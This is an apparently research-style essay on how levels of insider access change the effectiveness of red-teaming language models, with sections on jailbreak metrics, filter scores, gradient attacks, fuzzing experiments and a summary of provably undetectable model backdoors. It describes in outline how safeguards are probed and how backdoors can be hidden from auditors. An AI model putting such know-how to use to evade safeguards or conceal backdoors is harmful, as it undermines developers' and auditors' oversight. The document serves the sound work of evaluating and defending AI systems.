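# How Much Insider Knowledge Improves Adversarial Testing of Language Model Systems

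## Levels of access and how their value is measured

Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail before real attackers or ordinary users do. For a language model, failing might mean giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data or obeying commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Some red teams see only what a customer sees, while others work with the developer's design documents, internal scores or even the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers have reasons to limit such access, since leaks could expose trade secrets or help attackers. So it matters how many more failures, or which other failures, testers find with each kind of inside knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, warns that red teams with limited access or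 resources often miss flaws, so finding none doesn't show that the risk is low.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. One filter scores the user's message for danger, and another scores the chatbot's draft reply. A tester who has only a chat window and gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or one of the filters, so each rewording of the request is partly a guess.

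A developer can give a tester inside knowledge one piece at a time. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's conversation) shows which refusals the developer requested in writing. The filters' scores let the tester learn from failed attempts. If a rewording lowers the danger score from 0.95 to 0.70, the tester can see progress even though the chat window shows the same refusal. Permission to switch off one filter lets the tester work on the other alone. A helpful-only model, a version without refusals, shows what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed. With the weights, the tester can calculate which changes to a message would make the model more likely to comply, or retrain the model to find out what information it contains. Records of training and of the developer's own tests show where to look and where others have already looked.

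Two companies described arrangements like this in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, received prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off some safeguards during the tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities and live filter scores. Both companies credit the access with better red-teaming. Neither account includes a comparison team limited to the chat window, so neither shows how much the access helped.

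### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines four kinds of access, three of which take their names from software testing.

| Access | What the tester gets | What this allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks developed on a different model and carried over |
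| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the next word | Automated search guided by those signals |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Attacks calculated from gradients, attacks on the model's internal state, study of its mechanisms, retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Tests aimed at suspected weak points, checks of data and methods, tracing a failure to its source |

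Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the tester can run any white-box procedure through an interface but can't copy the weights. This access is about as useful for finding failures as having the weights.

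Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension from white-box access, not a higher level of it. Someone with every design document but no way to query the model can't run an attack. The fullest outside-the-box access goes to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to an employee's.

Other writers define the levels differently, which makes "grey-box" results hard to compare by label alone. The system prompt is one example. Casper and colleagues count deployment details as outside-the-box information, while *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) treats knowledge of the system prompt as grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed, and puts the system prompt under information.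 It also classes reasoning traces and helpful-only models as black-box access, because the tester still only reads outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals. The broad sense of grey-box access is the most useful for comparing experiments. It covers any inside signal or information about the running system, short of full access to its internals. But an experiment that gives testers the system prompt may have little in common with one that gives them filter scores, even though both are called grey-box.

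### What the case against black-box audits establishes

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they depend on hunches about which ones matter. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. With a finite set of queries, they can prove that a failure exists, but they can't prove that there are none without further assumptions.

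Part of this argument is pure logic. A white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, simply by ignoring the extra access. Let *B* and *W* be the sets of strategies open to the two testers, and let *F(a)* be the number of failures that strategy *a* finds within a given budget. Since *B* lies inside *W*,

$$\max_{a \in W} F(a) \ge \max_{a \in B} F(a).$$

This inequality needs no experiment, but it's a weak claim. It allows for a gain of zero, and it compares the best strategies available, which real testers may not choose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from earlier work on fooling image classifiers. Some defences distort the gradients, so attacks that rely on them fail, while an attacker who knows about the defence can get round it using ordinary queries. A tester who trusted the gradients would have done better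 without them.

The 2024 paper's evidence on how much more testers find in practice with greater access is more mixed than its title suggests. Gradient-based attacks dominate work on image models, but text is harder to attack this way because words, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradients calculated on an open model. This supports the value of gradients, but the attackers did not use the target's own weights. The better argument for white-box access may be that it reveals different failures, since gradient methods produce strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to type.

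There is less evidence from closed commercial models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that white-box access had proved most useful on open models and that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum requirement, because its results reflect how the system behaves in use and because overly broad access brings risks. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that more access allows more scrutiny. The disagreement is over whether the extra scrutiny justifies the risks, which depends on how much it improves testing.

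### Four ways to measure a gain

**Attack success rate** is the most common measure. It is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds at least once within a fixed budget. The budget matters enormously. If each independent attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved.

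Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of attacks on a Llama 2 model. A method that only varied the settings used to sample replies scored 89%, and a gradient-based method scored 31%. The sampling method had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, while the gradient method had one, so the scores don't show that access to gradients is unhelpful.

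The judge, whether a person or a program deciding what counts as success, matters too. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. These scored 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" had merely translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge error as

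$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly passes. They suspect that gibberish attacks produce more confused replies, which judges wrongly pass. Suppose white-box and black-box attacks both truly succeed 20% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of real successes, but it passes 20% of the failed white-box replies and only 5% of the failed black-box ones. The measured rates are 34% and 22%, a gain from access that doesn't exist.

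**The number of distinct failures** is more useful than the success rate to a developer making repairs, since a hundred successful attacks that exploit the same flaw call for one fix. The two measures can diverge sharply. *OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of automated attacks, reports one method that succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with very similar prompts, and another that tried a much wider variety and succeeded 11% of the time. Counting distinct failures is difficult because it requires deciding when two failures are the same.

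**Effort to the first failure**, measured in queries, hours or dollars, separates systems even when every attack eventually works. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks, single strategies that defeat safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system they tried. Yet the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures effort in more detail with a discovery curve, which plots the probability that testers have found a jailbreak against the number of strategies they have tried.

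**Detection rate** is the share of flawed models that the auditor catches. It suits audits where the auditor must say whether a model has a hidden flaw. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of sound models wrongly flagged, because an auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate.

These measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical experiment shows. Two equally skilled teams attack the same chatbot with 20 harmful requests and 200 queries each. One team has only the chat window, while the other also sees the filter's scores. The chatbot has one serious weakness, and a team that finds it can use it on 18 of the 20 requests.

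| | Chat window only | With filter scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to first success | 120 | 6 |
| Success rate after 100 queries | 0% | 90% |
| Success rate after 200 queries | 90% | 90% |
| Distinct weaknesses found | 1 | 1 |

With the scores, the search was 20 times faster but found nothing new. A paper could accurately report a very large gain in success rate with a limit of 100 queries, or no gain with a limit of 200.

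### What a fair comparison holds constant

To credit a gain to inside knowledge, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the test the same: the testers' skill and time, the version of the target, the active safeguards, and the judge. The collaborations with AISI changed several of these together. OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts, met with the testers roughly weekly, and kept altering the safeguards in response to their findings. This made sense for fixing problems, but it means nobody can isolate the value of, for example, seeing the monitor's reasoning traces. Switching off a safeguard is especially awkward because it changes the target as well as the tester's knowledge. The clean solution is to develop an attack with the safeguard off and then score it with the safeguard back on.

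Measurements of time should include the hours evaluators spend reading. Charnock and colleagues note that extra documents are less valuable in short evaluations because evaluators don't have time to read them all. Two attacks can also use the same number of queries but take different amounts of work. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the gradient-based method ran 250 rounds with 512 candidates each, about 128,000 in all, to produce an attack that got one counted reply per request. That work looks small when measured in queries to the finished system, but might not when measured in computing time.

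### Real attackers and the worst case

The right comparison depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defending a system against real adversaries from measuring its worst-case behaviour, and argue that the two purposes need different evaluations.

A test meant to find what real attackers could find needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) relays the criticism that AI red-teaming often lacks a realistic one. Testers can still legitimately use inside knowledge as a shortcut. A jailbreak found with the help of filter scores may also work from an ordinary chat window, and a patient outsider might have found it eventually. The tester then has to replay it under normal conditions and estimate how much effort the search would have taken without help.

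When an evaluation aims to bound the worst case, it doesn't matter that real attackers probably lack inside knowledge. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a capable adversary searching on purpose might find it. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. They argue that a defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A system prompt that users can get the model to reveal fails the second condition. Even a white-box search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a system is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) therefore proposes altering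 the weights or activations directly to estimate conservatively how well the model would withstand untested prompts.

OpenAI says that access in the AISI tests exposed certain failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing. Such a jailbreak adds little to an estimate of present misuse as long as the bans work, but it counts fully toward a worst-case estimate because an attacker who obtains a leaked copy can use it without having to develop one.

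## What theory predicts about testing with inside information

The simplest tester to analyse is one who knows nothing and tries inputs at random. Suppose each query has probability *p* of triggering a particular failure. The chance that *n* independent queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for small *p*,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A tester needs about 3,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries, and about three million to find one that occurs once in a million. Conversely, a tester who sees no failure in *n* random queries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*.

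### What a hint is worth

Suppose the developer's records show that it tested a filter only on short messages, and the tester guesses that long conversations will get past it. If all the failing inputs lie in a fraction 1/*k* of the input space, a tester who searches only there raises the chance of success per query from *p* to *kp*. But each test may take *c* times as long, because long conversations take longer to write and run. Measured in units of the original time per test, the total time goes from 3/*p* to 3*c*/(*kp*), a speedup of *k*/*c*.

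If a failure has *p* = 1/100,000, the uninformed tester needs about 300,000 queries. A hint with *k* = 50 cuts this to 6,000. If each of those uses as many resources as five ordinary queries, the total is equivalent to 30,000 ordinary queries, a tenfold reduction. If each used as many resources as 100 ordinary queries, the hint would double the total.

Reading the records also takes time. If it takes as long as running 10,000 queries, the informed tester's total rises to the equivalent of 40,000 queries, still far below the uninformed tester's 300,000. But if a failure appears once in 1,000 queries, the uninformed tester needs only 3,000 queries and finishes before the informed tester is done reading. Inside information should therefore help most when failures are rare.

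Hints can also be wrong. If a hint leads a tester to search only long conversations, the tester will never find a failure that occurs only in short ones. Splitting the effort equally between the hint and a blind search protects against this, and at worst it takes twice the effort of whichever search would have worked alone.

### How much extra cost perfect knowledge can justify

Software researchers have long puzzled over experiments in which random testing did almost as well as carefully planned testing. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, offer an explanation based on how long each test takes. They divide a program's inputs into groups so that either every input in a group triggers the same error or none does. A random tester picks inputs uniformly and may test the same group many times. An idealised systematic tester knows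 the groups and tries exactly one input from each, in random order, but takes *c* times as long per test because it has to analyse the program first.

Both testers want to cover a share *x* of the input space, meaning that the groups they have sampled contain at least that share of all inputs. (Böhme and Paul call *x* the "degree of confidence", but it isn't a statistical confidence level.) The random tester starts fast and then slows down as more and more tests land in groups it has already seen, while the systematic tester advances steadily. For targets of at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, the random tester gets there first on average whenever *c* exceeds roughly

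$$\frac{1}{ex-ex^2}.$$

At a 90% target the bound is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds to be more efficient. At 99% the bound is about 37. Systematic testing can be less efficient than random testing even at ratios well below these upper limits. If all groups are the same size, the break-even ratio is only about 2.6 at 90% and 4.65 at 99%. In simulations with 1,000 groups and four distributions of group size, it never exceeded 7 at 99%.

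Perfect knowledge adds little here because the target mostly measures coverage of large groups, which random tests hit anyway. It helps much more when the aim is to find as many errors as possible and the errors sit in tiny groups. In one such simulation, the random tester found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still do as well. Red-teaming looks more like this second case, since a jailbreak can be very dangerous while making up a negligible share of all possible messages.

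Böhme and Paul also analyse a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones once the expected wait for a new group exceeds the time a systematic test takes. On average it does at least as well as either method alone. With equal groups and *c* = 5, it should switch after covering 80% of them. A red team could similarly run quick attacks through the chat window until they stop finding anything new, then start the slower internal analysis.

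The assumptions favour the systematic tester. Real analysis never reveals the exact groups, and it tends to get slower as the easy cases run out, so Böhme and Paul expect that real methods can take even less extra time per test than the idealised one before losing their advantage. The theory also fits language models poorly because it assumes that an input which fails once always fails, whereas a chatbot that samples its replies may refuse a request and then comply with the identical request a minute later.

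### Why further failures get more expensive

Testers usually want to find many failures. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the number found grows with effort in fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs. They used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs, and simulated extra machines by speeding up the clock on the recorded runs. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. The number of bugs found grew at most linearly as effort grew exponentially.

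They illustrate this with a hypothetical. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes those, an attacker with 250 million machines should expect to find at most another five.

The explanation is that some failures are much rarer than others. If failure *i* has probability *pᵢ* per query, the expected number found after *n* random queries is

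$$S(n)=\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Suppose a system has one failure with probability 1/100, one with 1/1,000, one with 1/10,000 and so on. By the 3/*p* rule, finding them takes about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 queries, so each tenfold increase in queries finds one more failure. Böhme and Falk found the same pattern in simulations with a power-law distribution, in which a few failures are common and very many are extremely rare. The pattern disappears if all failures are equally likely or if only one is left.

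If one of two testers gets a hint that lets them find each failure in this example with a tenth of the queries, they will be about one failure ahead, whether the budget is 3,000 queries or three million. But the other tester will need ten times the budget to catch up. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to reach the same bugs or the same coverage, because even a small increase in bugs or coverage within a fixed time can represent an enormous saving of time.

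The testing effort required still grew exponentially, even though the fuzzers in these experiments had an inside signal in the form of reports on which parts of the code each input had reached. But how testers used this signal mattered a lot. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that shared their discoveries did far better than 32 that didn't. Those that didn't share scaled little better than fuzzers with no inside signal.

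A hint may also help more with some failures than with others. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk collected, pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, since better feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Knowing how a particular filter works might raise the chance of triggering one failure from one in a million to one in a hundred, and leave the chances of the rest unchanged. The informed tester would then find different failures, as well as finding them sooner.

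### What gradients add

Access to a model's weights can give the tester a direction to search in. Suppose an attack consists of *d* adjustable numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and a score measures how close the attack is to succeeding. With the weights, the tester can compute the gradient, which shows how to change all *d* numbers at once to improve the score. A tester who can only query the system can change the input slightly in a random direction and compare the scores, but this gives the slope in that direction only.

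*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) derives how many extra steps this restriction requires for convex problems, which are bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. The table gives the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible score, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the tester sees at each step | Steps needed | Relative to gradients, if *d* = 1,000 |
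| --- | --- | --- |
| The gradient | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Two scores under the same random conditions | *d*/ε² | 1,000 |
| One score, with new random conditions each time | *d*²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

Duchi and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so no cleverer query-only method can do substantially better across all such problems. The gap between the last two rows is interesting for systems that behave randomly. It suggests that letting testers repeat a query with the same random seed could be valuable even if they never see the weights. (The gap mostly vanishes for linear problems.)

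Gradients would lose their advantage in number of steps if each of their *d* components took as much computation as a query, but they usually take less. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) notes that a standard technique computes the whole gradient with at most four times the computation needed for the score, although it needs enough memory to store the intermediate results. Nesterov also found that query-only methods usually need at most *d* times as many steps as gradient methods. In the earlier example's terms, gradients act like a hint with *k* up to about *d* and *c* of about 4. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, the gain could be a factor of around 250.

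This theory doesn't fit text well, because words don't vary smoothly. The gradient can estimate the effect of swapping a word, but a swap is a large jump, so the estimate may be poor. There are about a million ways to change one token (a word or piece of a word) in an attack string of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. One gradient calculation can roughly rank all of them, but the tester still has to try the most promising ones. The gradient-based method that Nguyen and colleagues tested searches this way, so even with gradients much of the work is trial and error.

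The problem isn't convex either, and for non-convex problems Nesterov's guarantees cover only reaching a point where the slope is close to zero, which may be far from the best attack. The theory also leaves out the advantage that query-only testers get from knowing the language. They can rewrite a request as a story or a homework question, a large, meaningful change that would be hard to reach by adjusting one token at a time. A factor of *d* is therefore a poor guide to how much gradients help against a language model, which has to be measured.

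### Failures that no tester can find

The calculations so far assume that a tester who looks in the right place will see the failure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can hide the failure even from that tester. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

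One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, a tester would need about 10³⁹ queries under the 3/*p* rule.

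Cleverer black-box testing doesn't help, because no efficient algorithm limited to queries can tell the altered model from the original. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

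White-box access helps only partly here. Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature checker, so a tester who studies the network may notice it. But the tester still can't find an input on which the altered model behaves differently, because that would require forging a signature. An audit that counted only demonstrated failures would record none, even if the tester had found strong evidence of a backdoor.

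Their other construction also works against white-box testers. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the supposedly random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every value in the hidden layer, which reverses the decision. A tester with all the weights and training data still can't efficiently distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, if certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, based on a different hardness assumption.

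Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover this second backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training then adjusts all the weights, as it does in a language model. But they show that fine-tuning isn't a dependable remedy. A developer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They don't claim that this alteration would be hard to spot.

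Outside-the-box access could succeed where inspecting the finished model fails. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers the bank supplied or could verify. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof is much less useful if the bank relies on the company's expertise to design the procedure. This precaution makes sense if the developer might be malicious, but accidental failures have no secret key protecting them, and the theorems give no reason to think they are equally well hidden.

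### Predictions for language models

Researchers can test the random-search model in red-teaming experiments by plotting the probability of having found a given failure against effort on a logarithmic scale. If a hint only narrows the search, the informed team's curve should have the same shape as the uninformed team's but be shifted left by log(*k*/*c*), and both should eventually reach the same height. If the uninformed team's curve levels off lower, its methods are probably missing some failures altogether. These two cases will be hard to distinguish in short experiments, because the curve for a very slow search also looks flat.

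If the failures of language models follow a power law, inside information should save a lot of effort in finding any given failure but only modestly increase the number found. It should also matter more as safeguards improve, because failures then take longer to find and reading the documentation is more likely to save time overall. Ordinary users will find failures in a weakly defended chatbot in less time than an insider needs to read its documentation.

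None of these results establishes how large *k* and *c* are for a system prompt, a filter score or a set of weights, or how often such information misleads testers. The answers depend on the system and on what the testers already know. An expert who has broken ten similar filters may gain little from seeing the design of the eleventh, and random search would then be far too weak a baseline.

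## Fuzzing with and without coverage feedback

Software fuzzing provides some of the cleanest measurements of how much inside information helps testing, because researchers can run the same tool with and without it. The information is code coverage, a record of which parts of a program ran on a given input. A fuzzer that otherwise detects only crashes can use coverage to detect when an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, even if the program doesn't crash.

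### How the loop works

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, did much to make this approach popular. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022), in *Registered Report: Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, describe its workings. In outline:

1. AFL adds a few instructions to each block of the program's code, so that the program records every jump from one block to another. Fuzzing researchers call such a jump an edge.
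2. The tester supplies some starting files, known as seeds, and AFL puts them in a queue.
3. AFL takes a file from the queue and makes many altered copies. It flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, inserts values that often cause trouble (such as zero or the largest possible integer) and splices in pieces of other files.
4. AFL runs the program on each copy and reads the record of edges.
5. If a copy crashes the program, AFL saves it for the tester. If a copy reaches an edge that no earlier input reached, AFL adds it to the queue. It throws the other copies away.
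6. AFL goes back to step 3 and continues until the tester stops it.

The record also counts how often each edge ran. AFL sorts these counts into eight ranges, starting with 1, 2 and 3 and ending with 128 or more, and treats a move into a new range as a discovery. This lets it detect that an input repeated a loop more times than before, without saving a new file for every extra pass. The record fits in 64 kilobytes, so it is quick to check, but two edges sometimes share an entry, which can make AFL miss new code.

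AFL needs no information about what the program is for or which code is dangerous. It doesn't even need the source code, since it can collect coverage by running the compiled program in an emulator.

### Why visible progress matters so much

Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first four bytes match a fixed signature, and a bug lies just behind that check. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that fills in the four bytes at random needs on average

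$$256^4 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

tries. At 10,000 runs per second, this takes about five days.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and rejects the file at the first mismatch. The program runs slightly more code when the first byte is correct, so AFL keeps that file and makes further alterations to it. If each alteration gives a random value to one of the four bytes, the chance of correcting the next byte is 1/4 × 1/256. Each byte takes 1,024 tries on average, and all four take 4,096, or less than half a second.

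The blind fuzzer also gets the first byte right about once in 256 tries. But it can't tell, so it throws the file away and starts again. More generally, let *qᵢ* be the chance of getting past step *i* on one try. The blind fuzzer must pass every step on the same try, while the guided one can pass them one at a time:

$$\text{blind tries} = \prod_i \frac{1}{q_i}, \qquad \text{guided tries} = \sum_i \frac{1}{q_i}.$$

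A hint that narrows the search reduces the effort by a fixed factor. Coverage feedback lets the fuzzer solve one step at a time, so the numbers of tries needed for each step are added rather than multiplied, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of steps. At the same speed, the blind fuzzer would need about 900 years to match a six-byte signature, while the guided one would need about a second.

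This works only if the program's branches reflect partial progress. If the program compares the four bytes in a single operation, a file with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a file with none, so coverage doesn't register the partial match. One remedy is to split large comparisons into small ones that AFL can solve in turn. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) includes a version of AFL that does this with a modified compiler.

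Another remedy is to give the fuzzer the answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole*, extracted constants from each program's code and let AFL insert them into its test files. Over 21 programs, with five runs of 24 hours each, this "dictionary" raised the average number of edges covered from 4,626 to 5,094, a gain of 10.1%. They then built a fuzzer that picks constants separately for each file, using only the ones that the program compares against when it processes that file. It covered 16.1% more edges than the best fuzzer in their first comparison. It also exposed 37 previously unknown bugs, only seven of which any of the other fuzzers found. (This count starts from the new fuzzer's own discoveries, so it leaves out any bugs that only the others found.)

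### Experiments that remove the feedback

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran AFL on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with coverage tracking on and off. They generally ran each configuration at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time. When runs started from an empty file, the median number of crashes was 382.5 with coverage tracking and zero without it. The result reversed when runs started from one valid video, with a median of 102 crashes with tracking and 5,000 without it.

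The first result fits the four-byte example, since random changes to an empty file are very unlikely to produce anything that FFmpeg recognises as a video. The second is harder to interpret because AFL uses coverage to discard crashes that resemble earlier ones, so with coverage off it may have saved the same crash thousands of times. The round figure of 5,000 also looks like a limit on how many crashes AFL saves. Even so, the blind fuzzer clearly crashed FFmpeg easily when it started from a real video.

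Fioraldi and colleagues ran a broader experiment that removed only part of the feedback. AFL normally keeps any input that produces new coverage. Their variant keeps an input only if it beats the highest score so far, which rises with the amount of code the input runs and how often it runs it. The variant still measures coverage, but it often discards inputs that reach new code. For example, if one file has set a high score by running a long loop, the variant will discard a file that has just got past the first byte of a signature.

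They used the benchmarking service FuzzBench to test both versions on 25 programs with known bugs, and planned 20 runs of 23 hours for each program. FuzzBench's *fitness report* gives the results. On average, AFL's median coverage was 90.6% of the highest that any run achieved, against 67.7% for the variant, so AFL covered about a third more code. Over all runs, AFL found 179 distinct bugs, 22% more than the variant's 147. One program, which reads Parquet data files, accounted for 85 of AFL's bugs, even though the analysis included only 13 AFL runs on it. Excluding that program, AFL found 31% more bugs than the variant.

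These averages combine very different results from different programs. On a video decoder called libhevc, the median AFL run covered more than 11 times as much code as the median run of the variant, most of whose runs got stuck near the start. On libhtp, which parses web traffic, AFL found an average of 3.0 bugs per run and the variant found 0.35. Across all 20 runs, however, AFL found five distinct bugs and the variant found three. AFL's advantage on libhtp was therefore more than eightfold for an average single run, but less than twofold for 20 runs combined.

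On the PHP interpreter, AFL covered more code than the variant but found only 4 bugs, while the variant found 12. The variant hardly got beyond the code that the seeds reached, so Fioraldi and colleagues compare it to a black-box fuzzer. They suggest that the bugs were in this early code, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy, and that AFL spent its time exploring elsewhere. With its better feedback, AFL found more bugs than the variant overall, but it missed 56 of the 235 bugs that the two fuzzers and a hybrid of them found between them.

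More detailed feedback isn't always better either. In another experiment, Fioraldi and colleagues changed AFL to record only whether each edge ran, not how often. The totals in FuzzBench's *edges report* are almost identical, with 179 bugs for normal AFL and 181 for the simplified version. Normal AFL did much better on libhevc (11 bugs against 1), where the counts apparently helped it get past an early barrier. It did worse on PHP (4 against 11), perhaps because counting made it save many similar files and waste time on them.

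### Language models and hardware

Some newer fuzzers have a language model write the test inputs instead of altering files at random. *PILOT* (2025) does this for command-line programs. The model first sees a path of function calls that leads to a chosen part of the code. It then writes tests, learns which functions on the path they reached, and tries again. In an experiment on ten programs, with five target functions each, removing the feedback reduced function coverage by 17.9% and branch coverage by 27.5%. But this also limited the model to one attempt, which may explain part of the loss. The description of the path was roughly as useful as the feedback, since removing only the description reduced function coverage by 19.8% and branch coverage by 27.9%.

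*FunFuzz* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that test compilers. Favouring test programs that added coverage raised total coverage by 25,933 lines in the G++ compiler and 47,888 in Clang. Favouring test programs that failed to compile increased coverage on G++ but reduced it by 31,902 lines on GCC.

The evidence for coverage feedback is less favourable in computer hardware. *SoK: You Find What You Seek* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys 52 fuzzers that test chip designs and cites an evaluation, Encarsia, in which two processor fuzzers found the same deliberately inserted bugs whether their coverage feedback was on or off. Changing the seed programs did change which bugs they found.

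One possible reason is that common measures of hardware coverage don't track what exposes bugs. Abarajithan and colleagues give the example of four switches that each select one of two signals. Turning all four on and then off again scores 100% on one popular measure. Yet over ten clock cycles the switches have about a trillion possible histories, and a bug may appear only after one particular history. Once the fuzzer reaches 100%, the measure can't guide it any further.

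### How fuzzing evaluations mislead

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. They used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to show that such problems can change an evaluation's conclusions. They mainly compared AFL with AFLFast, a version that devotes more testing to rarely used paths through the program.

Most of the papers appeared to compare single runs. On the program nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. In the FuzzBench reports, AFL's runs on libhevc found one bug in total in one experiment and 11 in the other, because a single run found all 11.

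The time limit can also affect which fuzzer does better. With one set of seeds on nm, AFLFast led after 6 hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant. The choice of seeds can be just as important. AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes on nm to AFL's 448 when both started from an empty file, but the medians were 24 and 23 when they started from a small valid program.

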